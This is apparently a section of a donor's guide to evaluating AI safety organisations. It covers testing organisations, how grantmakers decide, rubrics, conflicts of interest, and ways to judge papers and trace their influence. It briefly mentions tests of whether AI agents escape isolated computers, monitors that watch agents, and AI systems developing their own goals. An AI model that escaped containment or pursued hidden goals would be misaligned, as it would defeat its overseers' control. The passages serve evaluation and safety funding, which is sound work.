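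The essay also exaggerates how much testing depends on existing law. Apollo hopes that test results will help bring about new laws. Several commenters similarly argued that working tests make a law easier to write, because legislators hesitate to demand tests that nobody knows how to run. This is plausible, but it could be used to excuse any amount of testing for any number of years. Testers who claim to be helping to bring about regulation should be able to name a bill and explain how their methods would be used to enforce it. The essay's claim that no company has acted on an outside test can be checked against the release records of particular models.

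The essay's second argument is that when experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, the burden of proof should be on companies to show that it won't. Testers instead let companies carry on until somebody demonstrates a danger. Britain's AI Security Institute says that its tests are not meant to designate any system as "safe". Apollo admits that current methods can at best show that a dangerous ability is present, not that it is absent.

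One commenter answered that the public already carries this burden wherever companies may do anything the law does not forbid. The commenter compared AI to medicines in the United States, where firms could once sell whatever they liked. Congress did not require them to prove both safety and effectiveness before sale until 1962, after public outcry over one disastrous drug. The commenter thought earlier, weaker rules had helped make this requirement possible. The history gives some support to both sides, since the earlier rules were useful but the regulator gained real power only after a scandal.

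Another commenter thought the essay overstated its case but added a further argument against testing. Officials who hear that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may relax, and later wish that someone had pushed them harder. A donor can look at how a tester words such findings.

The third argument is that testers are not independent. AI companies decide whether testers get access to a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms. METR's chief executive said in an interview that METR's work up to then had not provided meaningful oversight, partly because it had no formal permission to alert anyone to what it found. People also move between testers and companies. METR's chief executive had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and the British institute's chief technology officer had led OpenAI's governance team. According to the essay, unnamed insiders say they can't criticise the companies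 publicly without losing access.

The most detailed reply described the argument about staff as guilt by association. Financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee, because few other people understand it. The same commenter thought the fear of losing access was a much better criticism, which seems right. A shared former employer makes a lenient report somewhat more likely, but if a tester withheld or watered down a report to keep its access, that would be direct evidence that its testing was compromised. Still, another commenter wanted at least one competent testing organisation with no social ties to the AI companies.

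Apollo had raised part of this problem in 2023. A tester with only a few large customers has reason to flatter them, as financial auditors did before the 2008 crisis, so Apollo wanted regulators to choose the auditors. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Donors to testing organisations therefore need to ask how much of their income comes from the companies they test. A newer nonprofit, Averi, tries to set standards for independent audits but does not perform them, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to be OpenAI's policy chief, another example of how few experts come from outside the industry.

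In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht worries that politicians may stop trusting test results if testing comes to look like part of AI developers' publicity. Frightening results can advertise how powerful a product is, and developers have used them this way.

### An attempt at a GiveWell for AI safety

In 2025, Lydia Nottingham tried to estimate how much good an extra donation would do at each AI safety nonprofit, as GiveWell does for global health charities. She described the result in *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*. She first had to narrow a field of more than 50 organisations, and found that "technical" and "governance" were not very helpful categories.

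Nottingham divided organisations by theory of change instead. "Guarding" organisations try to ensure that companies build or release a model only when it is safe to do so. They include testers and groups that campaign for standards or a pause. "Robustness" organisations develop techniques that would make a model safe enough to pass safety checks, or safe to use where no checks exist. "Facilitating" organisations help the others. She also separated work on today's models from work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because she doubted that methods for today's models would carry over.

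Donors who use this division have to state what they believe. Those who expect AI companies to solve the technical problems once they are under pressure should favour guarding, while those who expect the checks to fail, or the companies to do the technical work badly, should favour robustness. But two organisations in the same category can differ enormously in quality, and Nottingham still had to compare them.

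She chose robustness work on superintelligence, partly because outsiders find it harder to understand than the other kinds. She found 13 organisations, six of which were publicly asking for donations. After about 20 hours she was "pretty unsure" how to rank the six, and said 100 hours might have led her to quite different views.

More time would have helped Nottingham, but some of the information she needed was private. Often a donor can see only an organisation's own appeal for money and perhaps that larger funders have not supported it. The lack of support is hard to interpret. For example, Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus, one of the 13, but not others on her list, and she could not tell whether it had turned them down or they had never applied. Longview's website showed only three AI grants in any detail.

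Economists call this problem adverse selection. If well-informed funders have already funded the best opportunities, the ones left for small donors will be worse than average. Mowshowitz suggests that donors give where they have personal knowledge and can explain why the large funders didn't give. An organisation may be an excellent choice if the large funders have never heard of it, but probably not if they rejected it after months of investigation.

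Nottingham proposed that Manifund, the funding website, collect anonymous opinions from experts, with ready-made verdicts such as "Right idea, wrong team". She also wanted applicants to explain why they had not found money elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already gives outside donors some of this information. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that its evaluators would have recommended with a larger budget.

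### How the large funders decide

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on the judgement of a few evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. Its 2026 round has six for the main track and three each for the smaller freedom and fairness tracks. In 2025, nine of its twelve recommenders let the fund publish their names.

Before the recommenders consider an application, one of a separate group of trusted people must normally approve a "speculation grant", a quick payment that also guarantees the applicant a place in the round. The fund says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. The share of all applicants who receive one is lower, because most of those who don't are never evaluated.

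Each recommender then enters into a computer program how much good successive amounts of money would do at each organisation. The program takes the recommenders in turn and allocates money according to the values they entered (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Suppose one recommender thinks an organisation's first $100,000 would do a great deal of good and its second half as much, while everyone else considers the organisation useless. The organisation can still get the first $100,000, because one enthusiastic recommender is enough. The recommenders discuss the results over several meetings and can change their values. Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, has the final say, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

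This method suits unusual ideas that a committee might vote down. It also records each judgement as a set of numbers, though the numbers are only as good as the investigation behind them. Mowshowitz spent more than the required hours on the process in both 2024 and 2025, but he still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and relied heavily on rules of thumb.

Coefficient Giving uses its own staff to assess applications. Its published criteria for AI governance grants include the applicant's theory of change, track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, as well as the budget's cost-effectiveness and the size of the grant. It says it weighs these "holistically", so applicants can't tell how much each one counts. It is more specific about subjects for technical research. *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025), published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, describes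 21 areas and marks the funder's favourites and those that must meet a higher standard.

Hiring difficulties also limited its grantmaking for a year or two, according to Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

Longview publishes a list of questions it considers. Its grant recommendations to donors include numerical predictions of the main outcomes and their probabilities. These predictions are close to what a donor needs, but outsiders can't check them unless Longview publishes them with the results.

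The Long-Term Future Fund has one manager investigate each application and score it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add scores. It funds applications whose average score passes a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. The score has no fixed components, so two managers can give the same application a 3 for unrelated reasons. One of the fund's managers once suggested rating grants by how much they reduce the probability of catastrophe, but has since concluded that such estimates are too difficult and funders mostly have to rely on qualitative judgements.

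### Scoring rubrics

Green-Lowe considers all of this far too informal. He spent five years at HomeBase, which ran grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. Applicants were scored against a rubric, a written list of criteria setting out how many points each was worth and what an applicant had to do to earn them. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance, and up to two for helping them to increase their income. Where numbers weren't suitable, the rubric described the result in detail and independent judges scored each part. Everyone could see the final scores.

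He contrasts this with the rejection letters his own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, received. Open Philanthropy wrote that the group's probable impact did not clear its "especially high bar" for lobbying organisations, and expressed doubts about the group's political skill. These reasons match some of the published criteria, but Green-Lowe could not learn from them how many meetings, edits to bills or press mentions would have been enough. Longview wrote only that it had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. He argues that with clear targets in 2023 he might have changed the group's plans, or turned down money for work he could not deliver.

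Rubrics also make favouritism harder. An evaluator who likes an applicant for no good reason must either give an honest low score or lie about whether the applicant met a written standard, and most people dislike lying outright. Green-Lowe would let funders override the total score if they explained why. He calculates that a funder granting more than $100 million a year for AI governance could pay for this work with about half a percent of that money.

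One grantmaker objected to Green-Lowe that organisations would do whatever earned points. If a funder rewards meetings with Congress, advocates can fill their calendars with junior aides who have no influence. This is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to push it up. A rubric that rewarded papers would similarly encourage researchers to split one good paper into three thin ones. Green-Lowe proposes scoring the quality of meetings as well as their number. He points out that restaurants know what hygiene inspectors look for, and that the cheapest way to pass is usually to clean the kitchen.

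That answer works when a funder measures something close to its goal. A homeless person who moves into an apartment has already received most of the benefit the funder wants. A policy paper has not yet helped anyone, and Green-Lowe says funders get almost no feedback on which governance grants reduce risk. The points in an AI safety rubric would therefore be guesses. He shows that other foundations use rubrics, but not that their grants do more good as a result. A rubric would still make a funder's guesses consistent and let outsiders criticise them. It would be more useful if it gave points for named users and dated predictions, which a reviewer can check later, rather than for publications.

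A single rubric would also work badly for some funders. The Long-Term Future Fund deliberately employs managers who disagree about what matters, and one of them doubted that any well-functioning fund has formal criteria. Green-Lowe suggests that when managers disagree like this, each should publish a separate statement. In one such statement, *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, a grantmaker explains that they support only projects that might delay or prevent the arrival of a superintelligence with goals hostile to ours. An applicant who works on AI and unemployment can tell from this not to apply.

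### Checking past grants against results

Funders could also learn which of their methods work by reviewing old grants. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this for two of the fund's early rounds, at least two years after the fund paid out the money. He excluded five grants because of possible conflicts of interest, which left 23 worth $803,650. He searched for each recipient online and judged the result himself.

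Sempere rated six grants more successful than expected, five as successful as expected, three less successful than hoped and three unsuccessful. He found very little information about the remaining six, which had received 36% of the money. So 48% of the grants met or exceeded expectations if all six unknown ones disappointed, and 74% if none did. He put the success rate at 30% to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money than to the share of the grants.

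The ratings mostly describe outputs. Robert Miles received one of the best ratings. He was given $39,000 to make videos about AI safety, and his average views per video then rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere says it is still uncertain whether the videos produced researchers, donors or any wider change. A $50,000 grant kept a community centre in Moscow open, and the evidence for its success came partly from the organiser's own account. The fund supported a wide range of projects at the time, so the results are not a success rate for AI safety research. Sempere also did not look at rejected applicants, who might have done equally well.

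Two of his findings are still useful to donors. People who had already done similar work seemed to do much better than those who had not. Some recipients appeared to have produced nothing until he followed up and found work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a quick search can be unfair to them. He kept most of his assessments private because a mistaken public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

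Sempere at first found the success rate disappointing, but then thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Many funders expect most of their grants to fail and hope that a few will succeed spectacularly. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, for instance, compares the fund's approach to venture capital. This approach can be sensible, but funders can also use it to excuse any result unless they state the odds beforehand. If each grant has an independent 10% chance of a major success, a funder who makes 20 grants will see no successes 12% of the time. With 40 grants that falls to 1.5%, so a funder who still has no successes should conclude that its odds were too optimistic.

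### When the money comes from the companies under study

A donor's own finances can affect what research gets funded and what researchers are willing to publish. For example, a donor-advised fund that holds $50 million in Anthropic shares might pay for a $1 million study of Anthropic's safeguards. If the study finds a serious fault and the shares fall by 5%, the fund loses $2.5 million. Even if the donor never mentions this, the researchers can work it out, and they will want another grant next year. The conflict also affects the choice of subjects. A shareholder would be more comfortable funding a study that helps the company fix its products than a campaign for a law that would delay them, and may even profit from a study that embarrasses a competitor.

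The Anthropic pledges could make this problem much larger while the donors hold their shares. Older funding also has ties to AI companies. Coefficient Giving's money comes largely from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now develops advanced AI models. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* points out that Open Philanthropy funded both Apollo and OpenAI, and its author adds in the comments that Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy, has gone to work at Anthropic.

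None of this proves that a funder has suppressed or softened any research. A donor who has promised shares to charity may care more about safety than about the share price, and may have joined the company for that reason. But such a donor probably believes that the company is more responsible than its rivals, and that belief can bias their choice of grants even after all the shares are sold. Refusing all such money could also leave the companies with fewer outside critics.

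Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules deal with only part of the problem. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, for example, recommenders with ties to an applicant may answer questions about it but can't fund it. That rule covers friendships and jobs, but a funder's shares in an AI company affect every grant. It would help more if donors sold their shares before choosing grants, or paid for several years in advance with no right to see results before publication. An organisation can protect itself by limiting how much of its budget comes from people with a stake in any one AI company.

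### Expectations to fix before giving

A donor can write most of these expectations on one page and have the organisation agree to them. The page should be short, because paperwork takes researchers away from research. Mowshowitz goes further and favours unconditional grants to people with a strong record, because people who must constantly justify their work start to choose projects that are easy to justify. For exploratory research, where nobody can yet name a user, the page can instead name a research result and the date it is expected. Small donors have little power to demand this, but an organisation could publish one page for all of them.

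The example below describes an invented $300,000 grant to test whether AI agents can escape from the isolated computers that developers run them on.

| What to write down | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Output and cost | Two test reports and a published method for $300,000 |
| Who must use it | The team that approves releases at one named developer |
| What they must do differently | Delay the release or add safeguards if agents escape in more than 5% of runs |
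| Deadline | First report within nine months, and at least four weeks before a release |
| Sign of failure | The developer refuses access, or releases a model that scores above 5% with no new safeguard |
| Probability | 40% that the developer gives access in time, and 30% that it then acts on a bad result, or 12% for both |
| Without the organisation | The developer's own staff would run a less demanding test |
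| Without this donation | Another funder would probably pay half the cost |
| Possible harm | The developer advertises a good result as proof of safety, so each report must explain what the test can't show |
| Conflicts of interest | No income from the developer, and at most 20% of the budget from people who own its shares |
| Right to publish | The developer may remove security details but cannot block the findings |
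| Who checks, and when | An outside reviewer, whom the donor pays, after 12 months |
| What happens next | Renew if the developer changed a release because of a report, reconsider if it gave access but no model scored above 5%, and stop if it refused access or ignored a bad result |

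## Judging the papers

Few organisations publish a page of expectations like the one above, so a donor usually has to start with an organisation's existing papers. A careful evaluator counts them, estimates the organisation's share of the credit for each, judges their quality and their relevance to the danger the donor cares about, and then divides the result by what the work cost. Each step involves a choice that can reverse a ranking, and even a perfect calculation would not show whether anyone used the research.

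### Counting papers and sharing the credit

The longest attempt to do all this was a series of six annual reviews, covering 2016 to 2021, by Larks, a pseudonymous writer with a background in institutional investment. Larks read as many of each organisation's papers as time allowed and compared them with its budget, much as a stock market analyst compares companies. Larks announced the end of the series in August, in *Larks's Quick takes* (2022).

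Even counting an organisation's output requires a rule about what qualifies. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Larks that its main achievements included posts on its own research forum. Larks gave credit only for finished papers, which made 2017 look like a poor year for the institute after a good 2016. Larks admitted that anyone who counted the posts would find it much more productive.

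Paper counts also depend on when the evaluator looks, and an early count can miss good work that comes later. In December 2016 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had no research on its website, more than two years after it began work. It told Larks that several pieces were in peer review, and it had apparently struggled to hire. In the 2021 review, Larks called one of the centre's papers excellent. The paper examined whether European competition law would let AI companies cooperate on safety.

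A safety organisation may keep a result private because it would also help companies build more powerful AI, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later did with most of its work. Larks saw no good way for donors to handle this, because funding people who say "trust me" invites charlatans, while refusing to fund them encourages researchers to publish things that should stay secret.

Most papers have several authors, often from different organisations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities and divided credit for each paper equally among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations. This reduced the totals by about two-fifths. Larks instead gave most of the credit to the first author's organisation, because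 in computer science the first author has usually done most of the work.

The two rules can give very different results. If a paper's first author works at a nonprofit and the other three are university professors, the nonprofit gets a quarter of the credit under equal division and most of it under Larks's rule. Equal division also penalises a nonprofit for persuading three professors to work on safety, which may have been the most useful thing it did.

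Sometimes none of the organisations asking for money deserves credit for an important paper. Larks thought the best paper of 2016 was arguably "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which listed problems that ordinary AI researchers could work on. It was written mainly by researchers at Google, Stanford and Berkeley, so a donation to any of the nonprofits under review would not have paid for it.

### What citations measure

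Citations are an attractive measure because an evaluator can count them without reading the papers. Strauss and colleagues took 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) from January 2020 to March 2025 and, with the help of an AI model, classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this research than any of the six universities in the study.

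The gap is smaller when measured by papers instead of citations. Only Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any single university. Across all generative AI research, OpenAI had 64 papers after adjusting for shared authorship and Carnegie Mellon University had 878, but OpenAI had slightly more citations (17,709 against 17,030). On AI in finance, 36 university papers and nine company papers had almost the same number of citations in total.

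Companies may do more useful research, since they have the most capable models and the computers to experiment on them. Even after accounting for topic, Strauss and colleagues found that company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%. But researchers also cite papers for explaining widely used products, and citations don't show who had an idea first. Companies often refine concepts that universities developed.

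A single missing paper can greatly change an organisation's citation total. The database had no citation count for OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by 73%. The paper describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may also have sped up AI progress. Judged by citations, it would be one of the great successes of safety research, but a donor cannot tell from citations whether it made the world safer or more dangerous.

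Citations can still be evidence of influence on other researchers. Within about a year of "Concrete Problems", Larks found roughly 95 papers that took up its questions. Larks later noted that weak papers raise its citation count as well as good ones, so an evaluator has to read some of the citing papers to see whether they build on the work or only mention it in a list.

Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, so citation counts are less useful to a donor assessing an organisation's newest staff. They undercount the influence of policy research even more, because a legislative aide who copies a clause into a bill does not cite its source. Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities, so their figures don't cover donor-funded nonprofits such as Redwood Research or METR. They also did not collect costs, so the companies' lead could come from larger budgets.

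Scientists in other fields have faced these problems for decades. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which a group of journal editors and publishers drafted in 2012, opposes judging an article or a scientist by the journal's average number of citations per article. A few highly cited articles can raise that average. The Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research measurement published in 2015, allows numbers to support expert judgement but not to replace it. It recommends measuring an institution against its own mission, allowing for differences between fields, and avoiding false precision. By that standard, a donor could reasonably compare citations for two interpretability papers from the same year, but not for an interpretability paper and a draft law.

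### Reading for quality

Expert judgement requires someone to read the papers, and few donors can. Larks had followed the field for years but admitted not understanding the mathematics in some papers, and did not check most of the proofs. Essays on strategy were easier to judge, although Larks thought technical research was much more valuable. An evaluator in this position may favour the work they can follow.

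Peer review helps donors less than they might hope. By 2021, Larks was complaining about many weak papers that proposed little more than having an AI system learn ethics from data. Larks thought journals and conferences were very bad at filtering them out. Researchers mostly ignored such papers without saying so in public. Several times, Larks learned only by chance that a respected colleague had strong arguments against work Larks had admired. An outsider would be even less likely to hear such criticism.

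Larks gave more credit for new results than for clearer explanations of old ones. New theorems add to earlier ones, but a new introduction to the field often replaces the last. Larks also asked whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written the same paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did well on this test because almost nobody else was working on its problems. However, researchers may also neglect a problem because it isn't worth solving.

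Research can be useful without reporting a success, but a count of papers would give each such result one point at most. In 2017 Larks praised researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for a paper on having a person step in when an AI system is about to make a catastrophic mistake during training. The researchers concluded that their method would not work for larger systems, which can save others from trying it. AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future course of AI, found a serious error in an earlier paper on expert forecasts.

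A donor also has to choose whose papers to read. When Open Philanthropy reviewed one institute in 2016, it asked to focus on papers by recent employees, because new donations would pay for people like them. Larks objected that productive new staff can hide a decline among the founders, just as a company can buy growth to hide a failing core business. Recent employees' papers are better evidence of what a new donation will achieve, but a donor should also check the founders' papers if the donation will help pay their salaries.

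A donor who can't judge the work could pay two specialists from outside the organisation to read the same five papers without consulting each other. The donor should pick some of the papers at random, since even a weak organisation may have five good ones to offer. If the specialists disagree sharply, the donor shouldn't put much weight on either opinion.

### Whether the work is about safety

An excellent paper may still do nothing for safety. One common reason is that a test of safety may actually measure how capable a model is in general. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined this problem by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, with the models' general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores rose closely with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore raise those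 scores by training a bigger model, then announce the increase as progress on safety.

The idea is easy to see with five invented models, ranked from 1 (least capable) to 5 (most capable). On safety benchmark X, the same models rank 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. On benchmark Y, they rank 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. A standard measure of agreement between two rankings is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*),

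where *n* is the number of models. A result of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For benchmark X the squared differences add up to 2, so the result is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For benchmark Y they add up to 14, and the result is 0.3. If an institute reports that scores on X have improved, the likeliest explanation is that the models have become more capable. An improvement on Y would be better evidence that somebody had worked on safety.

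A benchmark can still be useful despite a high correlation, because a more capable model may really be safer in some respects, such as making fewer mistakes about medicines. But companies will make their models more capable whether or not a donor pays for safety research. Henry, the commenter who doubted that safety papers change anything, made a similar point about research that customers would demand anyway. Larks also gave less credit to safety research that made models more powerful.

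A low correlation doesn't guarantee quality either, because a benchmark that produced random scores would also have one. An evaluator still needs a separate reason to believe that the benchmark measures a real danger. *Safetywashing* proposes limiting the term "AI safety", in machine learning, to goals that researchers can show by experiment to be separate from general capability. This rule is useful to donors, but the paper's correlations come from models available by mid-2024. Evaluators need to recalculate them for current models, because a problem that once disappeared with greater capability may return in a different form.

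Even when a paper is clearly about safety, people disagree about which dangers matter. Strauss and colleagues think researchers pay too much attention to models in the laboratory and too little to products that people already use. By their count, only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found just 22 papers on how AI systems influence people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. They blame commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with existential risk.

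Larks took nearly the opposite view, treating unemployment and biased algorithms largely as distractions and valuing work on AI systems that could escape human control. A study of chatbots that keep teenagers talking late into the night would therefore get high marks for relevance from Strauss and colleagues and low marks from Larks. Reading the study more carefully won't settle this, so a donor has to decide how much each danger matters before scoring any papers. Otherwise, the donor will tend to give higher scores to authors they already like.

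Sorting papers by keyword can also miss relevant work. Strauss and colleagues identified the high-risk areas by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital", "phishing" and "sycophancy". In 2021 Larks admired a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute about preventing harm from AI systems that develop their own goals during training. A forum post clearly explained the paper's connection to such systems, which researchers call "mesa-optimisers". The paper never used the term, perhaps because of its reviewers, so a keyword search would have missed one of the papers most relevant to a donor worried about extinction.

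### Dividing by cost

Even after all this reading, Larks still had to rely on judgement. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent about $1.75 million and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) about $1.4 million. Of the five papers Larks considered most valuable that year, two came from MIRI and a third partly did, while FHI had written one with DeepMind. Larks nevertheless thought FHI's work more likely to be useful, because AI might develop in a way that made MIRI's mathematics irrelevant. However, nobody else would have done that mathematics. Larks gave money to both, somewhat more of it to MIRI, and published the decision in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first.

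The next year the Oxford institute asked Larks to leave it out. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group that studies several threats to humanity, had spent about $117,000 in total and produced a long survey of projects trying to build human-level AI, among other papers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent about $1.9 million, 16 times as much. Larks donated significant amounts to both, and admitted having again failed to make the choice scientific.

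By 2021 Larks put more emphasis on financial reserves in the reviews, dividing each organisation's cash and pledged funding by its planned budget for the next year. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley produced more research than Larks could cover, but it had about $11 million and planned to spend $1.75 million, so it could continue for around six years without another donation. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had enough for 1.7 years. Larks was generally sceptical of requests from organisations with more than about 18 months of funding. The Berkeley centre's papers could therefore be excellent value on average even if the next donation to it achieved very little.

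That year Larks donated to the Long-Term Future Fund rather than to any of the research institutes. Much of the best research came from companies or nonprofits that already had plenty of money, and other organisations had disclosed too little for Larks to judge them. Larks had also asked the organisations which of their peers they would most like to see funded, and the fund was the clear favourite. Some organisations may have hoped for grants from it, though Larks doubted that this explained the result.

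The reviews took a lot of time, and by then Larks had many conflicts of interest. In the 2022 announcement, Larks also argued that small donors had little left to decide. Their money would mostly replace a large funder's or go to organisations that a large funder had rejected, and Larks probably couldn't help with those no large funder had heard of. One reader replied that the reviews could now do more good by changing the large funders' minds. Less than three months after the announcement, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and one of the two large funders Larks had named, went bankrupt. Larks later said that some donors had found the reviews useful, but Larks had no measure of how much difference they made.

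An organisation's budget may cover more than its AI papers. In 2017 the Cambridge centre spent about £750,000, and Larks estimated that a bit less than half went on AI. On that estimate, dividing the whole budget by the number of AI papers would have made each one look more than twice as expensive as it was. The same mistake would penalise an institute that also trains newcomers or briefs officials.

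The table compares two invented institutes that spend all their money on research.

| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Papers | 24 | 10 |
| Papers per $1 million | 12 | 5 |
| Average share of the authors | 50% | 80% |
| Papers per $1 million after sharing credit | 6 | 4 |
| Average relevance to the donor's concern | 25% | 75% |
| Relevant papers per $1 million | 1.5 | 3 |

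Institute A starts with more than twice as many papers per dollar as B. Sharing the credit narrows that lead, and weighting the papers by relevance leaves A with half as many as B. B comes out ahead whenever the donor considers its papers more than 1.5 times as relevant as A's. A donor who shared the priorities of Strauss and colleagues might swap the two relevance scores, which would put A ahead by a factor of 4.5. Quality could matter as much as relevance. If specialists judged A's papers to be twice as good on average, the two institutes would tie under the original relevance scores.

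Multiplying averages like this works only if an institute's share of a paper's authors is unrelated to the paper's relevance. If A's staff write its most relevant papers alone and join large teams for the rest, the table underrates A. An evaluator with the full list should score each paper separately and add up the results. Trying several relevance scores also helps, because a ranking that changes from one reasonable guess to another is a poor reason to prefer either institute.

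### When AI systems do the research

AI agents make the number of papers an even weaker measure, because they can write code, run experiments and draft text for much less than a researcher's salary. If the cost of producing a paper fell from $100,000 to $5,000, an institute with $1 million a year could publish 200 papers annually instead of ten. If a specialist needed two days to check each one, checking them all would take 400 working days, nearly two years of one person's time. An institute that skipped the checks would look 20 times as productive as before, though readers might have no more results they could rely on.

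*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions from papers not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often agents fail, and newer models may do better. The papers' authors may also have preferred their own approach. Still, they knew the questions well enough to see problems that a donor skimming a finished paper would probably miss.

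Cheap papers can still be useful for safety. For example, an institute could use agents to repeat other people's experiments, which researchers often neglect because journals and funders prefer new findings. But a donor can no longer treat a rise from ten papers to 40 as a sign that an institute has improved, because its rivals can buy the same agents. The donor would learn more by asking who chose the research questions, who checked the results, and how many of the results an independent team has reproduced.

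Evaluators may want to use AI models to read the extra papers. Strauss and colleagues tried this on a small scale by asking two models what share of papers on testing AI systems dealt seriously with products already in use. The answers ranged from about 15% to 35%, and both models left many papers unclassified. When the researchers pressed one model to classify the rest, it put most of them in the laboratory category. A donor who relies on a model to sort 200 papers should have a specialist sort 20 of them without seeing the model's answers, and discard the model's ranking if the two often disagree.

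## Finding out whether anyone used the research

A specialist can confirm that a paper is sound without learning whether anyone acted on it. To find that out, a donor has to look at the decisions made by the research's intended users and trace where the ideas behind them came from. This takes days per paper, so it makes sense only for an organisation's two or three largest claims of influence, plus perhaps one ordinary paper the donor picks at random.

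### A procedure for tracing use

The evaluator first lists the intended users by job and employer. For the hypothetical monitor that watches AI agents, the list might include the engineers who run agents at four developers, the staff who write those companies' safety policies, and two government testing institutes. An organisation with a specific theory of change already has this list.

The next step is to search what those users publish. AI developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release, and safety policies, which explain what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, and governments publish guidance. The evaluator should search for the paper's distinctive terms, definitions and thresholds as well as its title, since people often use a paper's ideas without citing it. If a phrase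 is missing from every version of a policy published before the paper but appears in the first version published after it, the policy's writers may have taken it from the paper. The evaluator should also check whether other people used the phrase before the paper came out, because a match on a common phrase is weak evidence of influence.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps. They work best when the interviewer starts with an open question, such as where a requirement came from, and names the organisation only afterwards. Once people hear the name, they have reasons to overstate the organisation's influence, since companies like to appear open to outside advice and officials like to appear well read. Someone who opposed the change can be a better source than someone who championed it.

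Then the evaluator looks for rival explanations. A company might have added a safeguard because of an accident, a new law, a competitor, a large customer or its own research. Finally, the evaluator grades the link between the research and the decision. A simple scale might work like this:

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Weak | The research came first and could plausibly have reached the user |
| Moderate | The user cites it, credits it or reuses something distinctive from it |
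| Strong | The user also says what they changed because of it, and no rival explanation accounts for the change by itself |

Each link in the theory of change needs its own grade, because a company may clearly have adopted a method that has never prevented any harm.

Citations get only a moderate grade because companies also cite research that didn't influence them. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% probability that a paper changed a company's safety policy, and then finds that the policy cites it. If companies cite 80% of the papers that change their policies and 40% of similar papers that don't, the probability rises to

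(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46%.

Suppose someone who helped write the policy then names the paper as the source without being prompted. If that happens in half of cases where a paper mattered and a tenth of cases where it didn't, the probability rises to 81%. These inputs are invented, and the second step assumes the person isn't just repeating the policy's citation.

An evaluator can also work backwards by taking ten recent changes to a developer's safety policy and asking where each came from, instead of asking an organisation for its successes. The organisation then can't choose the examples, and the donor also learns if the organisation had no part in any of the ten.

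### Contribution analysis and impact case studies

Evaluators of public programmes have for decades used a version of this procedure called contribution analysis. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed it for programmes that cannot run an experiment and whose results also depend on many other people. The evaluator states the cause-and-effect question, writes down the theory of change and its risks, gathers existing evidence, and writes an account of what the programme contributed. The evaluator then looks for more evidence where the account is weak and revises it.

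TASO's *Contribution Analysis*, guidance from a British centre that studies access to higher education, gives four conditions for claiming a contribution. The programme must have a reasoned theory of change, it must have carried out its planned activities, and the expected chain of results must have occurred. The evaluator must also have assessed other influences and either shown that they were minor or acknowledged their share. Most AI safety organisations could meet the first two conditions with a plan and a list of publications, but they and their critics disagree about the last two.

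According to BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, the final report of a contribution analysis should judge how much confidence to place in the contribution and in its importance. To calculate expected value, a donor also needs the probability that the result would have occurred without the programme. The quality of contribution analyses also varies. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* addresses evaluators' uncertainty about what the method involves and which claims it can support.

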